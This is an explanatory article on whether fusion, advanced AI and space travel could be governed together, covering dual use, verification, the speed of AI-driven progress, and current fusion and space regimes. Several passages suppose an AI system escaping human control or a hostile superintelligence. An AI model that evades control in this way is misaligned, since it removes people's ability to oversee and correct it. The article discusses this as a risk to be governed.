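# Shared global governance of fusion, advanced AI and space travel

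## What would it mean to govern fusion, AI and space travel together?

Governing fusion, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and space travel together would mean managing them through shared rules or institutions, rather than leaving each to its own treaties, agencies and national laws. Supporters see all three as transformative technologies, meaning they could change economies, military power or human life on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. No international body has authority over all three. Proposals range from a world authority with its own inspectors to regular talks between governments, though some writers think separate national rules would work better.

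### The three technologies

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, as the sun does. Today's nuclear plants use fission, which splits heavy nuclei such as uranium. Dinov (2025) estimates in *Back to the future*, a comparison of nuclear energy with AI, that one kilogram of fusion fuel could yield as much energy as 10,000 tons of fossil fuel. The radioactive waste would be bulkier than a fission plant's, but mostly low-level and faster to decay. A reactor has to hold its fuel at around 100 million degrees Celsius, however, and nobody yet sells electricity from one. Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans a plant in Virginia for the early 2030s, while Dinov puts the chance of commercially viable reactors by 2075 at only 45 to 75 percent. Draper and Kamnuansilpa (2018), in *Nuclear fusion is coming, but will it power peace or war?*, worry about fusion-powered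 aircraft carriers and railguns, and about the collapse of economies that depend on fossil fuels if a private company perfects the technology in secret. Very large-scale fusion would also heat the planet directly. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that temperatures would rise by tens of degrees if fusion produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, which by their figures would take about 5,000 times today's energy use.

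Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best of them. Much of the promise lies in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress, estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent. If that continues until AI effort matches human effort, total effort would jump, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Longer healthy lives and great material abundance could follow. They accept that fields with slow or costly experiments would speed up less. *Extinction of the human species* describes three kinds of danger, which are that people could use AI to fight more destructive wars, that AI could speed up hazardous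 science beyond anyone's ability to govern it, and that people could lose control of a system more capable than they are. MacAskill and Moorhouse add a political danger, that a ruler with automated forces would no longer need soldiers and officials who might desert.

Space travel covers sending people or machines beyond the atmosphere, from weather satellites to crewed missions and, perhaps some day, mines and settlements on other worlds. In the long run, it could bring material abundance, since the sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), sees the main danger in that abundance, because a country or company that reached it first could outgrow all its rivals without military action. The first mover might have a very long lead. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord*, the researchers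 Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss the prospect that the United States could hold around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying. Nayef Al-Rodhan of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) raises a nearer danger in GCSP's *OuterSpace and AI* (2026), that a government may mistake a rival's routine manoeuvre in orbit for preparation to attack.

### Governance, dual use and verification

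Global governance means the rules, bodies and habits by which states and others manage shared problems. It exists today without a world government. Some of it rests on treaties, which are written agreements that bind the states that join them, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Much of it is not legally binding, including the Artemis Accords on conduct in space, which the United States has signed with other countries.

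Fusion, advanced AI and space travel are all dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. A fusion reactor could power a city or a warship, and the rocket that launches a weather satellite can also launch a spy satellite. Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, applies the term to AI because states can turn it into a weapon and because it may decide economic as well as military contests. Dual use makes agreements hard to write, because a total ban gives up the civilian benefits and any lesser restriction has to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones. Negotiators have faced this problem before, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) collects case studies of earlier security agreements to find lessons for AI.

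How well the parties can verify that everyone is keeping the agreement, whether by inspection, monitoring or technical means, depends on what inspectors have to find. A rocket launch is hard to hide. A fusion plant on the scale of ITER, the experimental reactor that the European Union and six other partners are building in France, is even harder to hide, although Draper and Kamnuansilpa describe three private designs that are roughly the size of a room. AI is harder to verify because software spreads and changes in ways that nuclear material does not, an objection that critics raise in the literature reviewed by *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). MacAskill suggests tracking computing hardware or researchers instead of software, which would catch a large new project more easily than an improvement to an existing one.

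### Four meanings of "together"

Someone who wants to govern fusion, AI and space travel together could have any of four arrangements in mind.

1. One body over all three. A single agency could license fusion plants, AI data centres and rocket launches and send inspectors to each, much as the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan of 1946 to put atomic energy and atomic weapons under the United Nations.
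2. One set of rules. Separate agencies could all apply the same principle, for instance MacAskill's proposal that major new laws and institutions, including those on AI rights and space resources, should lapse after perhaps 20 years unless governments renew them.
3. One negotiation. Governments could bargain over all three as a package, so that a country which gave ground on AI gained something on fusion or space, and then sign separate treaties. Diplomats call this issue linkage.
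4. One common forum. Governments could meet regularly to compare evidence and air complaints about all three, as they already do for AI alone in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*.

Some of these arrangements demand much more of governments than others. A forum requires them to send a delegation and accept some embarrassment. A single body with inspectors needs access to laboratories, data centres and launch sites that states guard closely, and the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which covered only atomic energy. So a good objection to a world authority may not apply to a common forum, and governments' willingness to attend a forum is little evidence that they would let inspectors in. The arrangements can also be combined. A negotiation might produce a body, or a forum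 might slowly produce common rules.

Copying an institution from one field to another is not joint governance, though the two are easy to confuse because writing about AI so often discusses nuclear technology. Many scholars have proposed an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. The new agency would have no say over reactors. Critics in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* doubt that it would work, since AI develops faster than institutions can adapt and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has united governments in fear of it. Some of them instead expect a regime complex for AI, a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. A strict treaty isn't joint governance either if it covers a single technology. The agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement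 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving today's safe applications available, but it covers only AI.

### Who joins which technologies

Very little has been written about governing fusion, AI and space travel together. Most writers discuss two of the three or make claims about all powerful technologies, so anyone arguing for governing these three together has to build much of the case from those arguments. But a good reason to govern AI and space travel together is not automatically a reason to include fusion.

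One short proposal touches all three. MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a January 2026 note in Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill*, proposes that a panel of experts decide when AI has begun to drive runaway technological progress. The United States would then pause its most advanced AI development for a month and convene other countries that had verifiably paused too, to draft a series of treaties. The suggested agenda includes limits on AI, the division of resources in space, and the deuterium in the oceans, a form of hydrogen that fusion plants would use as fuel. This would be one negotiation in the sense above, though MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still be in charge. The note mentions fusion in only one line, as a possible scramble for fuel, and does not discuss reactors.

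The writers who care most about fusion come from peace research. Elias Carayannis, a professor of technology and innovation at George Washington University, and John Draper, of the Center for Global Nonkilling in Honolulu, expect states to turn fusion into weapons as they did fission. With the retired Canadian science diplomat Balwant Bhaneja, they have called for a new Baruch Plan and, in *Towards Fusion Energy in the Industry 5.0 and Society 5.0 Context* (2020), for a global commission on fusion energy. Draper's 2020 paper extends this to AI, proposing that governments use a fusion breakthrough as the occasion for a universal peace treaty that would also restrain a superintelligence. *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) returns to the danger of a war waged with or by such a system. Fusion serves here as the diplomatic occasion for a treaty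 about war, so the proposal would still need rules on who licenses reactors or inspects data centres. Space gets little attention in this work, though the 2018 article by Draper and Kamnuansilpa, which asks the UN to regulate commercial fusion through the IAEA, looks forward to fusion-powered rockets.

Dinov ties fusion to AI more directly, through energy supply. Cheap and nearly limitless power would remove one of the constraints on AI's growth, and he calls the combination of fusion, AI and quantum computing a "lethal trio" that could set off arms races and upset financial systems. He wants a framework of checks and balances modeled on the global nuclear accords. Yet earlier in the same article he predicts that self-restraint, regulation and treaties will do little to control AI, citing the poor record on uranium enrichment, missiles and junk in orbit. He does not reconcile the two positions,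 and he makes a much stronger case that the technologies might need common oversight than that such oversight would work.

AI and space are the closest pair. MacAskill suggests restrictions on the use of space resources that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy had grown to 1 percent of the size of Earth's. The first condition would be literal joint governance, because events in AI would cause a rule about space to take effect. Al-Rodhan considers the data centres that several American and Chinese companies plan to put in orbit, where sunlight is nearly continuous. It is unclear which regulator would have authority over sensitive national data that a company processed there. An AI law that ignored space would miss such a facility, and so would the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which contains little about data. Al-Rodhan calls for cooperative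 oversight but does not design an institution to provide it, and his list of converging technologies includes robotics, quantum systems and synthetic biology but not fusion power.

Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*, place energy, computing and expansion into space on a single path, measured by how much power a civilisation commands. They project that humanity could harness energy on the scale of all the sunlight reaching Earth by about 2271, but the date depends heavily on the assumed growth of nuclear power. When they assume growth of 1.04 percent a year instead of 1.57 percent, the date moves to about 3235. The paper forecasts growth and does not propose a scheme of governance, so it is useful here only for the idea that the three technologies may develop as parts of one process.

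The broadest arguments for shared governance do not depend on particular technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some future invention could be so destructive that only far stronger global governance would contain it. The historian Michael Bess names climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI as dangers to the whole planet that need instruments on the same scale, and the InterAction Council's *A Planetary Leader's Handbook* combines plans for the environment, peace and prosperity with a framework for governing AI. These arguments can cover fusion and space travel only if someone first shows that both are dangerous enough, and neither is among Bess's four dangers.

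## Are these one problem or three?

Fusion, AI and space travel already depend on one another in some ways, and nearly all of these links involve AI. AI systems steer fusion experiments, AI companies sign contracts for fusion power, and SpaceX wants to put a million satellites in orbit to run AI. These links don't show that the technologies need the same rules. Cars and oil also depend on each other, but governments regulate them separately. An argument that fusion, AI and space travel are one problem has to show that they are tightly linked or that they pose the same kind of danger.

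### AI and fusion

The tokamak, the most developed type of fusion machine, uses magnets to hold a ring of plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken apart into charged particles. If the plasma touches the wall, it cools at once and the reaction stops, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI will help get fusion from lab to grid* (2025). Disturbances can grow within a few thousandths of a second, while a focused operator needs seconds to respond and a detailed simulation can run for days or months. Machine learning models are fast enough to respond in time. PACMAN, a control system from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, reads temperature, density and magnetic signals, checks them for errors and feeds them to several models that share their outputs, repeating the process about every 20 milliseconds. Its developers have tried it in five experiments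 on a working machine, with people still choosing the goals, according to SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*. A neural network also precisely controlled the plasma's shape at TCV, a Swiss tokamak, according to *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026), though the method is not yet in routine use.

It is less clear how much time this saves. In POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for 'Holy Grail' of Clean Energy*, Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, expects a simulated copy of the company's SPARC reactor to compress "years of manual experimentation into weeks". He has a commercial interest in the reactor, and his claim covers design but not construction. AI also has much less fusion data to learn from than text or code. ITER (2026) describes the data as scarce, expensive and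 scattered across old systems, and the next machines will run in conditions that no machine has yet reached. Materials may be harder still, because the reactor's structure has to survive years of neutron bombardment. Jacobs, in *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum*, considers this the most stubborn obstacle. AI can propose new alloys, but testing them under neutron bombardment still takes time.

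Money flows the other way, from AI to fusion. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from Helion, a Washington state company that hoped to open a plant by 2028 and reach 50 megawatts the following year, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*. Helion will owe penalties if it is late. Its latest prototype reached 150 million degrees Celsius, but the company says it needs 250 to 300 million, and no fusion device has produced more electricity than it consumes. Tom Lyon of the University of Michigan calls the deal "greenwashing" in The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*, because it lets Microsoft look committed at little cost. OpenAI has reportedly discussed buying as much as 50 gigawatts from Helion by 2035, a thousand times the first plant's target, according to POWER's *OpenAI in Talks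 with Helion to Secure Fusion Energy*.

Investors have taken the prospect seriously. Jacobs puts private funding at just over $1 billion for 2016 to 2020 and nearly $9 billion for the next five years. Helion raised another $465 million in June 2026 (Proctor, *Helion Announces $465-Million Funding Round to Support Fusion Energy*, 2026), and SPARC was about 80 percent complete by August (Trabish, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, 2026). AI's demand for power therefore already helps to pay for fusion research, but no data centre runs on fusion, and Microsoft says it will find its own electricity even if Helion fails. So a limit on fusion would not restrain AI for now, and the dependence that worries Dinov lies in the future.

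### AI and space

The orbital data centres that Al-Rodhan discusses would be another way around the shortage of power on Earth. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to fly up to a million satellites as data centres. It called the network a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (FCC, 2026), meaning one that can use all the power of its star. A legal briefing on Mondaq lists three more applications, for about 88,000, 51,600 and 100,000 satellites. About 16,700 working satellites are in orbit today, by one count in Ziady's *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres*, so SpaceX's plan alone would multiply the number by about 60.

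The FCC approved SpaceX's million-satellite Starmind constellation on 25 November 2026. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had all objected, and the filing lists collisions, failed disposal and casualties among the concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The approval covers only backup and emergency radio links for satellites between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. SpaceX must also file a final plan for avoiding debris before it puts any satellite above 600 kilometres, and meet deadlines, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The first satellite has to be working by 2033, 100,000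 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and all of them by 2040. The final stage would require about 250,000 satellites a year, while the whole world launched 4,544 spacecraft in 2025. SpaceX itself warned investors that the plan relies on "unproven" technologies, so this link between AI and space is still mostly a plan, with very little hardware built.

Even so, the plan clearly shows the gap between AI law and space law. The FCC's conditions cover radio, orbits, debris and deadlines, but not the AI systems the satellites would run. According to Mondaq, no single American regulator oversees orbital data centres, and the FCC thought it "premature to adopt" special debris standards for very large constellations. Other countries have even less say. Khotcholava (2026), in *The sovereignty question of orbital data centres*, warns that moving data centres into orbit could weaken developing states' control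 over their own data.

SpaceX would also be launching its own data centres, and it dominates the launch business. In 2025 it flew 165 of the world's 325 orbital launches, which carried 85 percent of all spacecraft and about 82 percent of the total mass, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches*. But much of that concentration came from SpaceX launching its own Starlink internet satellites, which accounted for 122 of its launches, according to Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025* (2026). Without them, SpaceX flew 43 of the remaining 203 launches, or about a fifth. Its share also varies, and in the second quarter of 2026 other companies launched 31 percent of spacecraft, according to BryceTech's *Bryce Briefing 2026 Q2* (2026). The American share of 99 percent that Parrack and Davidson discuss is a forecast about Starship and would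 be a considerable increase. If it comes true, a rule on AI in orbit would mainly have to bind one company and the government that licenses it, so the rule would be easy to enforce with Washington's support and close to impossible without it.

### Fusion and space

The fusion engine physically links fusion to space travel. A rocket gains speed by throwing material out of the back, and the faster the exhaust, the less propellant the ship has to carry. The gain in speed equals the exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ship's starting mass to its final mass. The best chemical engines have an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so a ship that needs to gain 10 kilometres a second must start out nearly ten times as heavy as it finishes. With an exhaust speed of 100 kilometres a second, which designers of fusion engines hope for, it would start only about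 1.1 times as heavy. Princeton Satellite Systems, a small American company, estimated in a NASA-funded study that such an engine could deliver a tonne to Pluto in four to six years. NASA's much lighter New Horizons probe took nine and a half years and could not stop there.

Nobody has flown a fusion engine, and one would need a reactor both better and far lighter than any that exists. The engine's thrust would also be too weak to lift a ship off the ground, so travellers would still need ordinary rockets to reach orbit, and launch companies would remain important. Fusion and space even compete in one respect, since fusion and orbital solar power are alternative ways to ease AI's shortage of electricity. If SpaceX's satellites work as advertised, data centres will have less reason to pay for reactors.

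Common ownership may link the three technologies more than physics does. Google develops advanced AI, and its DeepMind laboratory works with Commonwealth on controlling plasma. Google has also signed agreements to secure fusion power from Commonwealth and is exploring AI infrastructure in space. Proctor's *Google Invests in $468-Million Funding Round for German Fusion Group* (2026) reports that it has invested in the German fusion firm Proxima. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and holds a stake in the fusion company Helion, though he has left Helion's board, saying that he could not keep both positions. Elon Musk's SpaceX combines rockets with AI. A government worried about power over all three technologies could start by applying its existing competition and investment laws to these companies.

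### The argument from speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse give an argument for joint preparation that doesn't depend on any of these links. If AI brings a century of progress within ten years, as they expect in their paper for Forethought, governments would have to deal with many new inventions at once.

The calculation uses a model in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort raised to the power 0.75, divided by the existing level of technology raised to the power 2.4. The 0.75 is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and the 2.4 reflects ideas getting harder to find. When human research effort grows 4 percent a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year. To make it improve ten times as fast, effort has to jump about 21-fold at once and then grow 40 percent a year, which comes to roughly 620-fold over a decade. The calculation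 raises this requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for delays from laboratory work and physical labour. In its cautious scenario, AI stops benefiting from bigger training runs and doesn't speed up its own development. Effort still grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten million-fold over a decade, which far exceeds the requirement.

Human institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response. A government in that position could face new weapons, automated armies and claims on the Moon's resources within a few years, with no time to learn from its mistakes on one before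 it had to deal with the next.

The conclusion depends heavily on whether a huge number of extra researchers can be put to use at once, as the paper concedes in a footnote. If progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, a ten million-fold increase gives growth of about 19.6 percent a year, against the 15 percent that would count as a tenfold speed-up on that version's figures. The paper admits that the case is then no longer clear, particularly since ideas also get harder to find. Fusion needs expensive machines and slow trials of materials, so it is among the fields that AI would speed up least. Satellites and rockets also take time to build, unless robots take over the factories, as the paper expects they eventually would. A plausible order is AI first, then space industry, with fusion well behind. That still supports early preparation for AI and space, but it weakens the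 claim that the same institutions will have to deal with all three in the same few years.

### Who has to cooperate?

The economics of public goods offers a useful way to compare the three. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that the incentive to provide such a good depends on how people's contributions combine. Scott Barrett applied the idea to relations between countries in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

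Suppose three countries contribute 5, 3 and 0 units of effort.

| What counts | Example | Result | If the country at 0 adds 1 | If the country at 5 adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total | Keeping orbits clear | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| The best effort | Inventing fusion | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| The weakest effort | Preventing an AI catastrophe | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only one country needs to succeed at fusion, provided that it shares the result, and countries can leave the research to others without endangering anyone. The difficulty is deciding who pays for the research and who owns it afterwards. Ownership is already an issue because China filed 67 percent of the world's leading fusion patents between 2016 and 2023, while the United States filed 19 percent, according to figures from the Swiss firm EconSight quoted by the World Economic Forum.

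With AI, the careless country decides the outcome, because a system that escapes control in one place could do harm everywhere. The zero in the example stands for a country that could build such a system and takes no precautions. A country unable to build one doesn't lower the result, at least until it catches up. Barrett's best-known case of this type is smallpox, which the world could eradicate only by stopping it in every country, so rich countries had good reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. AI is harder because a country that skips precautions may pull ahead of its rivals, whereas nobody gains from keeping smallpox. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this advantage to tempt more careful countries into taking fewer precautions too, so paying the careless country might not be enough. Some would reply that the strongest AI could protect everyone from weaker and more reckless systems,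 in which case the best effort would matter more. That depends on whether AI favours defence over attack, which nobody knows.

Orbital crowding is a commons problem. Anyone may use an orbit, but each use depletes it, so orbits are not strictly a public good. An operator keeps all the revenue from an extra satellite and bears only a small part of the added collision risk. The fragments from one collision can cause others, as Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned in 1978. Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine estimated in 2020 that an annual fee on each satellite, rising to about $235,000 by 2040, would raise the long-run value of the satellite industry from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion. Their fee is the same in every country. If one government exempted its own companies, operators would have a reason to register there.

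Grouping these problems by the kind of cooperation they need does not separate them neatly by technology, however. If fusion grew enough for its waste heat to warm the planet, the heat would be a problem of totals, like orbital debris. Fusion research is a best-effort good, like asteroid defence, which needs only one competent space agency. Research on controlling AI is also a best-effort good, because a method that works in one laboratory can help every other.

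### Danger, speed, cost, detection and ownership

Other differences bear on what a common set of rules could look like.

| | Fusion | Advanced AI | Space travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Military use, shock to oil economies | Loss of control, new weapons, rule by automated force | Collisions, seizure of resources, misread manoeuvres |
| Speed | No net electricity yet | Large gains within months | Satellites within years, settlements much later |
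| Cost of entry | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Very high at the frontier, falling fast behind it | High for rockets, lower for small satellites |
| Detection | Easy for large plants | Possible for data centres, hard for software | Easy for launches, hard for computing in orbit |
| Private control | Growing, beside public projects such as ITER | A few companies | SpaceX above all |

Fusion differs from the other two in the danger row. If a fusion reactor malfunctions, it stops, and the worst fears about fusion concern what governments and markets would do with it. AI could cause a worldwide disaster that nobody intended.

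MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 1,000 units of computing today would take about four in five years. Reactors and rockets may also get cheaper, but they are not expected to do so nearly as fast. This is a problem for AI in particular, because a rule that needs to cover three companies this year may need to cover hundreds later.

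Orbital data centres would make violations harder to detect. Fusion machines are few enough to list. *Fusion entering implementation phase, says Grossi*, from World Nuclear News, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency counts more than 160 that are operating, under construction or planned. A government couldn't secretly put a data centre in orbit either, since anyone with a good telescope can count satellites. But nobody on the ground could tell whether the satellite was answering customers' questions or helping to train a superintelligence, and an inspector couldn't easily visit.

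### Would settling space make humanity safer?

Advocates of settlement, including Musk, see it as protection against extinction. If people lived on Mars and could survive without supplies from Earth, humanity would continue after a disaster that killed everyone here. The strength of this protection depends on the risks to the two planets being independent. If each planet had an independent 1 in 100 chance of such a disaster in a century, the chance of losing both in the same century would be 1 in 10,000. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that settlement helps only against disasters that strike one world at a time. It would help against an asteroid, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence, which could cross space more easily than people can. A Martian colony would also take a long time to become self-sufficient, and advanced AI seems likely to arrive first.

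Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks space settlement would make human extinction more likely. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he argues that the rockets that made spaceflight possible also made nuclear war quicker and easier to start. The techniques that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it, and settlers across the solar system would have them. Colonies would develop their own interests and, in time, perhaps their own biology, with no government above them to settle disputes. Colonists who depended on a central air supply might also be easy to oppress. He wants humanity to give up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future and instead use space to watch the Earth, support arms control and guard against asteroids through international cooperation.

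Much of this is a forecast about societies that don't exist, and it may be too gloomy. Colonies might trade peacefully, and diverting an asteroid towards Earth would probably take years, giving astronomers time to notice. But MacAskill and Moorhouse give some support to his account of the geography. They note that anyone who follows a rival into space must first escape Earth's gravity, which gives an advantage to whoever already has industry there. Between stars, they suspect that defenders have the advantage, because attacks take a lot of resources and a cloud of dust could destroy an attacker arriving near the speed of light. If so, the danger of war is greatest inside the solar system, and whoever settled the stars first might keep them indefinitely.

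Deudney has the better argument for this century, since a colony that can't survive alone offers no refuge and may still bring new weapons and conflicts. His plan also needs much more cooperation, because it fails if any country or company refuses to hold back, whereas a refuge on Mars needs only one to succeed.

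## What rules and bodies exist for each today?

Governments manage fusion, space travel and AI through separate systems, which differ most in how much is binding. Space has a treaty from 1967 that almost every country with rockets or satellites has joined. Fusion has national licensing rules and an international agency that encourages research but issues no licenses. No worldwide treaty covers AI, although the European Union has its own law and a growing number of governments asked for an international institution during 2026.

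### Fusion

The IAEA in Vienna inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear science, and its fusion work is mostly promotion. It publishes the field's leading journal, runs its largest conference and issues the *World Fusion Outlook* survey. In 2024 it also set up the World Fusion Energy Group, where ministers, regulators, companies and laboratories discuss their plans. The group met in Rome that November and in Chengdu, China, in October 2025. It cannot license a plant or bind its members. Kaiser, Rogner and colleagues pointed out in *Proposal for a global licensing and regulation framework for fusion energy* (April 2026) that fusion still has no place in the agency's organisational structure, and that several departments share the work.

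National regulators decide whether anyone may build a fusion plant, and most are moving away from the rules for fission. A fission reactor's operators must control a chain reaction, which fusion does not involve. A fusion plant would start up with a few kilograms of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, whereas a typical fission reactor contains around 100 tonnes of uranium. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that a fusion plant has more in common with a particle accelerator than with a fission reactor, since accelerators have similar magnets, vacuum vessels and cooling systems.

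Britain was the first country to put this into law. Its Energy Act of 2023 exempts fusion plants from nuclear site licensing and leaves them to the regulators of pollution and workplace safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept authority over fusion but plans to regulate it under its rules for radioactive by-products, and Congress gave it until the end of 2027 to finish. China's environment ministry decides case by case and seems to favour treating fusion plants like powerful accelerators. Germany's governing parties have promised to regulate fusion outside nuclear law. The EU as a whole is less settled. A working group of European fusion researchers recommended rules based on the IAEA's principles for fission plants, and France has already licensed ITER as a nuclear installation.

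Lighter rules make sense for fusion's accident risks, but fusion also raises concerns about weapons. Countries with nuclear weapons use tritium to make them more powerful, and most fusion companies plan to use it as fuel. Neutrons from fusion can also turn uranium or thorium into material for a bomb. IAEA safeguards, a system of declarations and inspections, cover uranium, thorium and plutonium but not tritium. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group have agreed to control tritium exports, but their guidelines apply only to trade and are not legally binding.

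If a country that had renounced nuclear weapons secretly made plutonium in a fusion plant, it would be breaking its existing agreement with the IAEA. But inspectors could miss it, because they have no routine reason to visit a plant that reports no uranium or plutonium. Kaiser and colleagues note that the same is true of high-power accelerators, and suggest working out inspection methods on ITER. A pure fusion plant needs no uranium, so finding some there would be a strong sign of cheating. The danger is fairly distant, because nobody has yet made a fusion plant work, and a government that wanted plutonium today would find a small fission reactor much easier to build.

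Kaiser and colleagues want to replace this patchwork with a Global Organisation for Fusion Energy. Their seven-point plan starts with the organisation and a core agreement under which the United States, the EU and Britain, and perhaps Canada and China, would accept one another's certificates for reactor designs. A country that only wanted to buy plants could join by accepting those certificates, so the separate agreements would gradually merge into one network. A buyer without a regulator could ask the organisation to do the job until it had trained its own. Members would have to accept inspections to check that nobody was producing bomb material. The remaining points are help for developing countries, paid for by the countries and companies that make the reactors, and a campaign to explain fusion to the public.

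The plan's main purpose is speed. Aviation took about a century to get from Britain's first air safety law in 1911 to a 2011 agreement between the United States and the EU to coordinate their approval of aircraft. *Global Licensing and Regulation Framework to accelerate the development and deployment*, the longer paper from January 2026 by Kaiser, Rogner and colleagues, reports that licensing a new fission reactor takes from a year and a half in Hungary to 11 years in Switzerland. If every country repeated that process for fusion, plants would arrive too late to help much with climate change.

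But the paper's figures suggest that fusion plants will be late anyway. Nuclear fission, wind and solar power each doubled about every two and a half years in their early growth. At that pace, a new source needs around 30 years after its first plant to supply 1 percent of the world's energy. If the first fusion plant opens in the 2030s, fusion would reach that level in the 2060s, well after the 2050 target for ending net emissions. Faster licensing would help only if governments also paid for much faster construction, a hope expressed in the paper.

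Accepting other countries' certificates carries a risk too. After two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, China and the EU grounded the model before the US, whose regulator had certified it. A buyer country without its own experts would have found that decision harder. Kaiser also sits on the board of a fusion company, Renaissance Fusion, which would gain from quicker approval. Still, the inspection clause is a good reason to take the plan seriously. Countries would accept inspectors to get reactors, the same bargain that brought many of them into the nuclear safeguards system.

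The organisation could be new or grow out of an existing one. Nearly every country belongs to the IAEA, which has experience with inspections, though Kaiser and colleagues expect resistance from people in the fission industry. ITER's members include most of the countries likely to manufacture reactors, but it has no simple way to admit new ones. If neither wanted the role, a commission backed by the International Energy Agency, which Carayannis and colleagues proposed, could be a first step.

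### Space travel

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 binds more than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Any country may explore and use space, but none may claim the Moon or any other part of it as territory. Parties may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and may use the Moon and planets only for peaceful purposes. Each government is responsible for its own missions and for what its companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise those companies' activities. It must also show "due regard" for other countries' activities and consult those countries before doing anything that could seriously interfere with them.

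The Outer Space Treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to a target on Earth. No court, inspectorate or permanent office enforces the rules it does contain. Parties may visit one another's stations on the Moon after giving notice, but they have no right to inspect one another's satellites. The 1972 Liability Convention makes a country pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if it was not at fault. Canada made a claim under the convention after a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over its northern territories in 1978. It asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and received 3 million in a diplomatic settlement in 1981.

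Enforcement is weaker for more dangerous activities, such as putting nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. The United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, but Russia denied the accusation and vetoed the resolution. Russia is still bound by the treaty, but nobody has the right to inspect its satellites before launch.

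Mining is the largest unsettled question. The ban on claiming territory doesn't mention minerals or ice. An American law of 2015 allows citizens to own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where fishers own their catch but not the ocean. The comparison works less well for ice on the Moon, because most of it lies in a few dark craters near the poles, and a company that mined a whole crater would remove what made it valuable.

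The 1979 Moon Agreement calls the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind", meaning that they belong to no state and all countries share their benefits. Parties promise to set up an international system for mining when it is about to become feasible, and to give special weight to developing countries and to those that helped explore the Moon. Only 17 countries are parties, and none of them can launch people into space. India and France signed but never ratified the agreement, and Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024 after joining the American-led Artemis Accords.

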